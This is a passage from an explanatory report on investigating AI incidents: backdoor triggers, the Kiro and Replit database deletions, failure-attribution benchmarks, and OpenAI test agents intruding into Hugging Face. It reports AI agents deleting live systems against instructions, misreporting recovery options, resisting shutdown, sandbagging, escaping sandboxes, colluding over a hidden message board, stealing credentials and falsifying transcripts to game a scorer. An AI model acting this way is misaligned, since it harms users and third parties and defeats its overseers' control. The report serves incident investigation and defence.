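Looking for an unknown trigger is harder. Neural Cleanse, for example, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, assuming that it is small. Shan and colleagues note that stronger attacks have got past the existing defences. Guessing the trigger by trying inputs is nearly hopeless if it is long enough. Three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion sequences, and testing a million of them per second would take about four years. Near misses don't help much, because Souly and colleagues' models usually behaved normally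 when given a similar phrase.

| Check | What the investigator needs | How it can miss tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Compare weights with a signed copy | Weights on the server and a trusted hash | The poison was already in the signed version |
| Compare checkpoints | Saved weights from several stages | Nobody knows which behaviour to test for |
| Trace a bad answer to training data | Training data, and for most methods the weights | The attacker removed the poisoned files afterwards |
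| Reconstruct a hidden trigger | Weights | The trigger is of a kind the method doesn't expect |
| Guess a hidden trigger | Inputs and outputs only | Nobody tries the right phrase |

All of these except guessing normally require white-box access, so mostly only the developer can use them. Businesses that fine-tune another company's model are a partial exception. They can't see its weights, but they have their own fine-tuning data, which is enough to use a tool like CodeTracer. They still can't check what the developer did before the fine-tuning.

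Even a developer can miss tampering when it searches its training data. Shan and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks into a server after the company has screened the data but before training begins. If investigators later examine the screened copy, they will find no sign of the tampering. Searching the data for the bad response would also fail in a case that Souly and colleagues cite, where Bouaziz and others (2025) taught a model secret responses that never appeared in its training data.

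Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore treat white-box test results as indicators, not as proof of a cause. A clean result is stronger evidence when the test finds real tampering more often. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden trigger and uses a search that would find 40% of such triggers, with no false alarms. A clean result lowers the chance only to about 6% (0.06 / 0.96). The 40% would also be uncertain, because researchers measure such rates on triggers they have planted themselves, and a real attacker may choose a different kind.

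## When an agent does damage, is the agent, its permissions or its user at fault?

An agent with the power to change things can do damage even if nobody has tampered with its model or its input. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a customer-facing system at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had failed for 13 hours in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI".

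### The AWS outage

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It said the outage was limited to one of 39 regions and to Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

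Both accounts can be true, because the Financial Times described the agent's decision and Amazon described the permission that let it take effect. Amazon did not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro had deleted the environment. The outage would not have happened if Kiro had chosen a smaller change or if the role had been narrower.

Removing either the decision or the permission would have prevented the outage, so a test that removes one cause at a time attributes the whole outage to each. Shah found the same over-counting in an artificial example where the outcome was bad only if two steps both failed. The Shapley value would attribute half the outage to each cause, but this equal split follows from the arithmetic and doesn't settle who was more responsible.

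Amazon's point about other tools shows that the role was dangerous, but not that a human engineer would have deleted the environment. Amazon could test whether one would by giving the same task and permissions to Kiro and to several engineers in a copy of the system. The company also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many changes engineers made with and without AI tools and how many of each went wrong, but Amazon's rebuttal doesn't include these figures.

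By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, so either someone had changed that setting or someone approved the action, perhaps without realising what it involved. The fault lies partly in the configuration if the setting was changed, and partly with the person who approved the action if it wasn't. The approval log should show which happened.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Amazon sells Kiro, and Engadget reports that Amazon managers wanted 80% of developers to use the tool every week. Employees who dislike that target may be more willing to blame the tool. The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

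In March 2026 Amazon had a similar dispute over outages in its online shop. Amazon said one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, but maintained that the cause was "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let the engineer's error spread too far. That is hard to accept as a full explanation, because the old wiki page, the tool's advice, the engineer's trust in it and the missing safeguard all seem to have contributed. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting.

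After the December outage, AWS made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems. Such reviews need not slow an agent down much if they cover only actions that change something. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that Kiro's own team uses to investigate alarms. In 96.9% of its tool calls, the agent only reads data, so a person would have to approve at most about 31 calls in 1,000.

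### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. By SaaStr's count, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing.

The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had enough access to break it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted live data, which "should never be possible". According to Fortune (2025), Replit then began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and to build a mode in which the agent can only plan. As with Kiro, the agent made a bad decision and its permissions allowed it to carry that decision out. But Lemkin had explicitly told Replit's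 agent not to make changes, so he is harder to blame.

The agent also gave a false account of the damage. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that he tried a rollback anyway and it worked. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done. Fortune reports a more cautious view, that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

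If an agent gives a false answer about restoring a database, an investigator would look at the agent's context to find out why. If the context contained nothing about recovery, the agent probably hallucinated the answer. If it contained instructions for a different database, the agent may have misapplied them. Concealment becomes more plausible if the agent had correct instructions for restoring this database and its reasoning mentioned them.

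A partly correct answer about data recovery can still be badly misleading. Under Replit's current rules, rolling back to a checkpoint never changes the live database, but the database's owner can separately restore it to any second within a set window, seven days by default. An agent that knew only the first rule could correctly report that a checkpoint would not help, but wrongly conclude that the data was lost. The safe course is to check the recovery tools directly, as Lemkin did.

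### Misunderstanding, poor judgement or an unintended goal

An agent that breaks a freeze may have misunderstood the instruction, or understood it and judged badly. It may also have pursued an unintended goal, such as finishing the task at any cost. Ezell and colleagues' category of cognitive errors covers flaws in both understanding and deciding, but a company needs to tell these causes apart, because rewriting the instruction helps with misunderstanding and may do nothing about an unintended goal.

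Investigators can test these explanations the same way they trace an agent's hallucinations, by changing one thing just before the harmful action and rerunning from there. The method in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits only what the model reads at that decision and compares samples of what the model does next.

Suppose a shop tells an agent to "clear out the old test orders", and it deletes some real ones. The agent's instructions also mention that the shop rates it by how few open orders remain. An engineer makes a copy of the system and runs each version 100 times. These invented counts show what each explanation would predict:

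| Runs in which the agent deletes real orders | Misunderstanding | Poor judgement | Unintended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| "Delete only orders marked TEST" | 1 | 24 | 26 |
| Original instructions without the rating | 29 | 28 | 2 |

Small differences mean little here, because the difference between 30 and 24 runs has a standard error of about six. The large drops are more informative but still need careful interpretation. A precise rule may also stop an agent that understood the vague rule but judged badly, because the precise rule leaves less to judge. And if the agent has learned to value a short list of orders for its own sake, removing the rating from its instructions may not change its behaviour.

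In 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut down its computer while it was solving a set of maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the sabotage stopped. The model had probably been trying to reconcile two conflicting instructions. But in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade reported that several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to.

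Unclear tasks can make agents look worse than they are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from a benchmark in which agents handled simulated airline bookings. It found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how reliably agents could succeed five times out of five. The paper also notes that an agent's instructions may come from the task, the scaffolding and the model's provider, and can conflict. An investigator should therefore read all of them before deciding that an agent ignored one.

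*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar test for systems in which one agent coordinates others. It guesses which step went wrong, rewrites the coordinator's instruction or plan at that step, and resumes the run from there. On two sets of tasks, this turned 18% and 28% of the failures into successes. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the guesses and left the rest open. A run that still fails is evidence against the guess only if the agents followed the new instruction.

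### Can investigators believe an agent's reasoning?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's intent often appears there first. In one test they cite, o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and so should answer some wrongly. A tester who saw only the answers might have concluded that the model was bad at physics. Testers could check the motive by removing the penalty and rerunning the same questions.

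A bad motive stated in an agent's reasoning is useful evidence, but the absence of one proves much less. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. If an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that something in the context influenced an agent, and the agent would mention such an influence 25% of the time, finding no mention lowers the chance only to about 43% (0.375 / 0.875). Newer models may disclose such influences more or less often, and carrying out a complicated plan without writing it down may be harder than using a simple hint without mentioning it.

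*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that language models frequently take actions that are inconsistent with their earlier reasoning. An investigator should therefore compare an agent's reasoning with its recorded tool calls.

Explanations that an agent gives afterwards are even weaker evidence. When Lemkin asked Replit's agent why it had deleted the database, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. A model generates such an answer from the conversation so far, including the user's complaints, and may have no access to the process that led to the deletion. People often say they panicked when they explain a mistake, so a model could easily write the same thing whatever had happened. The reasoning that the agent logged just before the deletion would be better evidence.

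### Using AI to assign blame

A long task can produce far more text than people have time to read, so researchers have tried using language models to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together, for example by searching the web and reading files to answer a question.

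Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step with the decisive error, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent about 84 hours on this, or 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their judgements, and they settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It was best at naming the responsible agent when it read the whole log at once, and usually best at finding the step with the decisive error when it read one step at a time. Its best results were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. The short logs had at most ten steps, so a random guess would have found the right step 19% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did when it read the whole log at once. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method found almost none of the decisive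 errors.

Models and methods have improved since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on parts of the benchmark with simple prompts. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that first works out which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, and a language model picks the decisive error.

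| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best result on each measure | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Newer models, simple prompts | Who&When, short logs | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Newer models, simple prompts | Who&When, long logs | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| DeFA, best result | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, best result | Who&When Pro, text only | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The rows are not fully comparable because the researchers used different parts of the data. Zheng and colleagues' scores on long logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests they had only 28 such logs. If so, a single log would change a score by 3.6 points.

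DeFA's 80.3% comes from an easier test. Researchers made the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). Each failure therefore has a known cause, and the rest of the run was good enough to succeed. On Deng and colleagues' 300 text cases, a model that simply read the whole log found the right step about 70% of the time, compared with 15% to 18% on the original benchmark. Accidents in real use, where several things go wrong at once, are probably more like those in the original benchmark.

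Some of the low scores on Who&When may be due to problems in its answer key. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of its cases and considered the experts' answer uncertain in 14. In seven of those, they found no clear error at the step the experts had marked. GPT-5 chose the marked step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

A model's stated diagnosis may also be an incomplete account of what it has detected in a log. Zheng and colleagues trained simple probes to identify the decisive step from the internal activity of open-weight models with no more than 7 billion parameters. On short logs, the probe for Qwen 7B was right 48% of the time, while the model named the right step at most 14% of the time. The gap may be different in larger models.

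### Where an error starts

A mistake often becomes visible at a later step than the one that caused it. Deng and colleagues describe a team of agents that had to count how many films appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the correct rankings. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and used the film below it. The wrong total, five instead of six, appeared only at step 19. An engineer who looked only at the last step might try to improve the agent's counting, although the counting was correct and the mistake was in the film selected at step 16.

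It can also be unclear which agent made the mistake. In a case Ma and colleagues describe, the coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a button that did not exist. Instead of reporting the problem, the browsing agent clicked something unrelated. Correcting either agent might have saved the task. When a person gives an agent a bad order, there is the same choice between correcting the person and correcting the agent.

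*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, the earliest deviation that led to it, from the decisive step, whose correction would have saved the task. The origin may come before the decisive step. Of 95 failed runs, 40 began with an agent's decision and the other 55 with something else.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that a label based on a finished log can't separate a cause of the failure from something that merely happened in the same run. It cites earlier research in which agents often didn't check their work even in runs that succeeded. A missing check in a failed run is therefore only a possible cause until someone adds the check and reruns the task.

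A successful rerun still doesn't show where the failure began. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether the proposed fix works, but acknowledges that a fix can work even if it doesn't address the earliest cause. In the film example, a final check at step 19 could have corrected the total without preventing the mistake at step 16.

Who&When also limits the possible answers to the agents and their steps. Wang, Li and colleagues consider this definition too narrow, because failures can begin before a task starts, for example in the prompt. Given the log of the AWS outage, such a tool would probably attribute the failure to Kiro's decision to delete the environment. It could not attribute it to the misconfigured role, which someone had set up before the log began. To test Amazon's explanation, an investigator would have to rerun the task with the narrower role and see what Kiro did when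 the system blocked the deletion.

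## How was the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face traced to OpenAI's test agents?

In the AWS and Replit cases, everyone knew which agent had done the damage. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its staff could see what the agents had done but not who was running them. The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills internally. They were not part of a commercial product.

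### What Hugging Face knew on July 16

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16. An intruder had reached some internal datasets and stolen several credentials. The company was confident that an autonomous agent had run the whole operation, carrying out many thousands of actions across many short-lived computing environments. It did not know which model the agent used, but suggested either a jailbroken hosted model (a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed) or an open-weight model without restrictions. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

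In Rid and Buchanan's terms, Hugging Face could answer the tactical questions and some of the operational ones, but it knew almost nothing about who was responsible or why.

Both of Hugging Face's guesses about the model suggested somebody who wanted to break into the company. In fact, a developer had reduced the safeguards on its own models for a test, and no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Heuer's table of competing hypotheses can't help if the right hypothesis isn't in it. The omission is understandable, because OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as the first known case of its kind. One hint was that the agent seemed to run on scaffolding made for security research, though a criminal could use such software too.

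### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts, and it first tried to investigate with hosted commercial language models. To analyse the log, it had to send them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

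The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. According to Hugging Face, the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. The refusals were probably not the main reason the culprit stayed unknown, because the company had already analysed more than 17,000 events by July 16.

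On July 27 Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between July 9 and July 13. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, counts 7,677 actions on July 11 alone. Most of the actions failed.

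Investigators reconstructed the intrusion from Hugging Face's platform logs and some of the agent's own logs. Hugging Face had recovered the agent's logs from an outside server, which the agent had used as a base, while it was stopping the intrusion. The investigators could then match the agent's commands with activity on Hugging Face's systems. Agreement between records from two separate machines makes a logging error or forgery in one of them much less likely. The agent had encrypted many of its commands and split them into pieces, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of these.

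The recovered logs also contained submissions to an evaluation, which would be unusual on a criminal's server. The submissions are good evidence that the agent was taking a test, but not of who set it.

The figure of 17,600 covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number is probably higher. The security company HiddenLayer points out that both companies reconstructed their accounts from the traces the intrusion left in logs.

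### What OpenAI had already seen

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software packages from Artifactory, a server OpenAI ran for this purpose.

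OpenAI had several warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using Artifactory to exchange messages with other agents, and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged probing of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and get into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

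On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement server. The tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). By July 8 the agents had internet access again and a new message board.

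Rebuilding was a sensible response to a damaged server, but the same models were still working on the same tasks, many of which they had never been able to solve, so they had as much reason as before to look for a way around the restrictions. The rebuild also wiped the message board, which made the repair look more complete than it was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Other staff had identified it on June 27, eight days before.

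The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet connected its own agents with the intrusion.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. By 17:37, responders had begun to stop the ExploitGym runs. They had no sign of a link to Hugging Face, because the alert concerned what agents were doing in OpenAI's own network that day. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, which had ended six days earlier. The investigation that traced the intrusion to OpenAI's agents therefore began with a separate event, and there would have been no such alert if the agents had stopped after July 13.

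### Matching the evidence on July 20

Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by asking Hugging Face for help with credentials it had found. OpenAI's agents had been storing tools and stolen data in somebody else's account on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from this account and contacted the company so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its intrusion. It had also come across the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

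| Match | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | The agents held keys that Hugging Face believed its intruder had taken | Two intruders may have had the same keys |
| The same storage account | The agents and the intruder kept material in the same place | The account's login details had leaked, so strangers could use it too |
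| OpenAI's hostname in Hugging Face's evidence | The intrusion had some connection with an OpenAI server | An outsider may have hijacked the server or planted the name |

A matching credential is stronger evidence when fewer people could have had it. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. They took others from inside Hugging Face's servers, and a match on one of those would be far stronger evidence. Hugging Face was also replacing some credentials as a precaution, so a credential's replacement doesn't prove that the intruder had used it. OpenAI concluded from this match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

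Someone can easily plant a hostname in a file, as happened with the copied build data in the Olympic Destroyer malware. The hostname is better evidence if Hugging Face's own systems recorded a connection to the server with that name.

All three matches would be very unlikely to turn up in two unrelated incidents. But a human hacker who had broken into OpenAI's Artifactory server and was working from there could also have left the hostname, used the storage account and collected the credentials. The matches are therefore not independent evidence against a hacker, and multiplying their likelihoods as in the refund example would overstate the case against the agents.

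The agents' transcripts, which record their reasoning and commands, rule out a human hacker. In one passage that OpenAI has published, an agent notes the time, to the second, when its command worked on a Hugging Face server. An investigator can compare that time with Hugging Face's logs, which neither the agent nor OpenAI wrote.

Identifying the model involved also required the transcripts, because the agents shared credentials. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. Anyone relying on the keys alone would have confused the two models.

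OpenAI (2026) publicly took responsibility on July 21 and named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later, it explained that the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. In its August report, OpenAI added that the prototype carried out most of the intrusion and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Hugging Face therefore had a rough answer to its question about the model within five days and a detailed one after about six weeks.

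The companies' first accounts of the break-in did not seem to match. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted on July 21 that OpenAI emphasised stolen credentials, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. Later reports show that the agents used both. Early accounts of one incident can easily differ when each company sees a different part of it, so the mismatch was only weak evidence against the link to OpenAI's agents.

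### What were the agents after?

Investigators revised their view of the motive once they could read the agents' reasoning. The best clue available to Hugging Face was that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. In July both companies concluded that the agents had been trying to steal the solutions to their test.

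For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

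The agents had quickly worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face partly to learn how to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

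The explanation that the agents wanted to cheat was therefore right, while saying they wanted the answers was at best incomplete. The stolen files alone would hardly have been enough to distinguish the two motives. The motive is less certain than the link between the two incidents, because Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the transcript reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

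### Attack, model failure or operational error?

Hugging Face treated the incident as an attack because an intruder was in its systems, taking credentials and private data. The company had to respond in the same way whether the intruder was a person or a program.

An attack is deliberate, however, and no person at OpenAI had told the agents to do this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that the agent issued destructive commands to cloud services only as dry runs, which simulate the effect. This suggests that it was not trying to do damage, but an intruder stealing data might also use dry runs to avoid attention, so the evidence against sabotage is stronger than the evidence against theft.

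In reasoning that OpenAI published in August, one agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but that it still had a goal to reach. At least for this agent, that is hard to reconcile with Forlini's suggestion in July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating.

OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, which makes it a model failure in the terms used here. Its review of the training records supports this. During one training run behind the prototype, the model increasingly probed surrounding systems for shortcuts, and some attempts earned rewards, which made the behaviour more likely. The test made things worse because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

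OpenAI also made operational errors. It let agents with reduced safeguards share a server that was connected to the internet, and on June 27 its staff let the run continue. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that adding the scaffolding and system prompt from its products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. But this doesn't excuse the model's behavior, because a well-aligned model shouldn't need those instructions to stay out of another company's servers.

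The agents also influenced one another. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. This resembles prompt injection, except that the message came from another agent in the test rather than an outside attacker. OpenAI could measure the message's influence with a removal test.

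Hugging Face was attacked, and the causes were a model failure and an operational error. A company in its position can't wait to learn the causes before locking the intruder out. For OpenAI, "attack" would have been a misleading diagnosis, because its security team would have looked for an outsider.

The security expert Bruce Schneier asks why the authorities aren't prosecuting OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped its author's control. He also thinks the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Nothing Hugging Face had published before July 20 ruled out a Chinese company's model.

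### What delayed the answer

An agent ran the first known command on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and the intrusion was matched to OpenAI's test agents about nine days later, on July 20. The delay was partly because the agents worked through a server and a storage account belonging to people unconnected to the test, so anyone who traced the intrusion back from Hugging Face reached those people first.

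Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 also named no hostnames or accounts, so other companies had little to check against their own logs. Publishing these details could have warned an attacker, as in the Careto operation, but a company can share them privately. If Hugging Face had found the hostname or the name of the storage account by July 17, when OpenAI got in touch, either one would probably have been enough to connect the intrusion to OpenAI's test agents.

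OpenAI's staff knew that test agents had reached the internet in May and broken into Artifactory in June. When Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent of unknown origin, OpenAI asked only whether it was a victim itself. It could also have searched its outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face. Any company that runs agents with hacking skills should probably also ask whether it is the source of such an intrusion.

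OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which uses software to check agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is easier to design a monitor to catch an incident that is already known. An early alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. An alert on June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, led responders to the right agents and server, but the run continued.

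## What has to be recorded, and how can the record be trusted?

Investigators could connect the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI's test agents because both companies had kept detailed logs. A company can't record a request after the fact, so it has to decide in advance what to log. Each item it records should help an investigator choose between possible causes.

### The minimum record

The table lists what an investigator needs for each request. The findings are invented examples from the shop whose assistant gave out a wrong bank account number.

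| Record | Possible finding | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Full context, including the system prompt | The wrong number is in a retrieved page | The model invented the number |
| Model and configuration version | The errors began two days before the latest release | The release caused them |
| Server and hardware | The errors are equally common on every server | One server has a wrong setting or a faulty chip |
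| Sampling settings | The temperature was the usual one | An unusual setting made the replies erratic |
| Retrieved documents with their edit history | The page has not changed for a year | Someone planted the number last week |
| Tool calls with their results | The order lookup returned the correct amount | The tool gave the agent wrong data |
| Identity and permissions | The assistant's account can't edit help pages | The assistant wrote the page itself |

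Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, scaffolding and any second model that checks the first one's replies. If a reply contains a suspicious link that a filter should have removed, an investigator who has only that reply can't tell whether the filter examined the link and let it through or never ran.

They also match each kind of record to the causes in their framework. The model's reasoning text, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps can help identify system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Users' prompts and outside material mainly reveal contextual factors. In the EchoLeak case, the reasoning text might show why Copilot's model followed the attacker's instructions.

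For tools, Ezell and colleagues want a record of what the agent tried to do, which errors came back, and the tool's state (such as the contents of a shopping cart) before, during and after the call. They also want to know how the agent got access, for example through the user's login, the developer's, or an account it created itself. A company should save the permissions that applied at the time of an incident, because it may well tighten them straight afterwards.

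### A log entry for the refund assistant

The entry below uses field names from *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and the newer list in *Gen AI*, both published by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software. The values are invented, and the shop added the two fields that begin with "shop".

```
time                        2026-11-12 09:41:07 UTC
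gen_ai.conversation.id      conv_7731
gen_ai.response.id          resp_58a2
gen_ai.agent.version        refund-assistant 4.2
gen_ai.request.model        examplemodel-latest
gen_ai.response.model       examplemodel-2026-10-20
gen_ai.request.temperature  0.7
server.address              eu3.provider.example
gen_ai.system_instructions  stored text A, hash 9f2c...
gen_ai.input.messages       stored text B, hash 41be...
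gen_ai.retrieval.documents  help-118 (0.91), notice-204 (0.88)
shop.document.revisions     help-118 rev 12, notice-204 rev 1
gen_ai.tool.name            look_up_order
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments  order 58213
gen_ai.tool.call.result     refund due 48.00, refund paid 84.00
shop.credential             support-bot: read orders, read help pages
gen_ai.output.messages      stored text C, hash c07a...
```

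(In practice, the document search and the tool call would have separate entries, linked to this one.)

If the wrong answers began on November 11, the model is an unlikely cause, because the version that replied dates from October. The notice is at revision 1, so someone created it as a new page rather than editing an old one. Suppose the document store's edit history shows that a supplier's account added it at 02:14, four minutes after the nightly deployment. If the deployment's own log of the files it wrote does not include the notice, the deployment did not publish it, even though the timing suggests a faulty deployment.

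The entry names both the model requested and the model that replied, because customers often request the latest version and get whichever one the provider is running that day. The shop can't see which chip handled the request, and the server address may belong to a gateway that passes requests on. The entry would probably not have revealed the misrouting at Anthropic in 2025. However, each reply has an identifier, and if the provider stores it with the server and chip type, the shop and the provider can combine their records.

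Some fields can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may not be the real one, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models. Reusing a recorded seed (the starting value for the random choice of tokens) makes an identical reply more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

A bigger problem is that monitoring tools may not record system prompts, messages or replies by default. OpenTelemetry recommends leaving them out unless the user turns on recording. Recording retrieved documents and the inputs and results of tool calls is also optional. A team that keeps the default settings may get model names, token counts and error types, but none of the text it would need for a removal test.

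When a tool does record retrieved documents, the minimum is an identifier and a relevance score for each. If the nightly update has since overwritten the page, its identifier leads to the wrong text, so the shop should also record the revision number and keep old revisions in the store. OpenTelemetry also advises against recording full tool definitions by default because they can be large. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description, and the default log would then lack the evidence. The shop can avoid this by storing each distinct definition once and logging only its hash afterwards.

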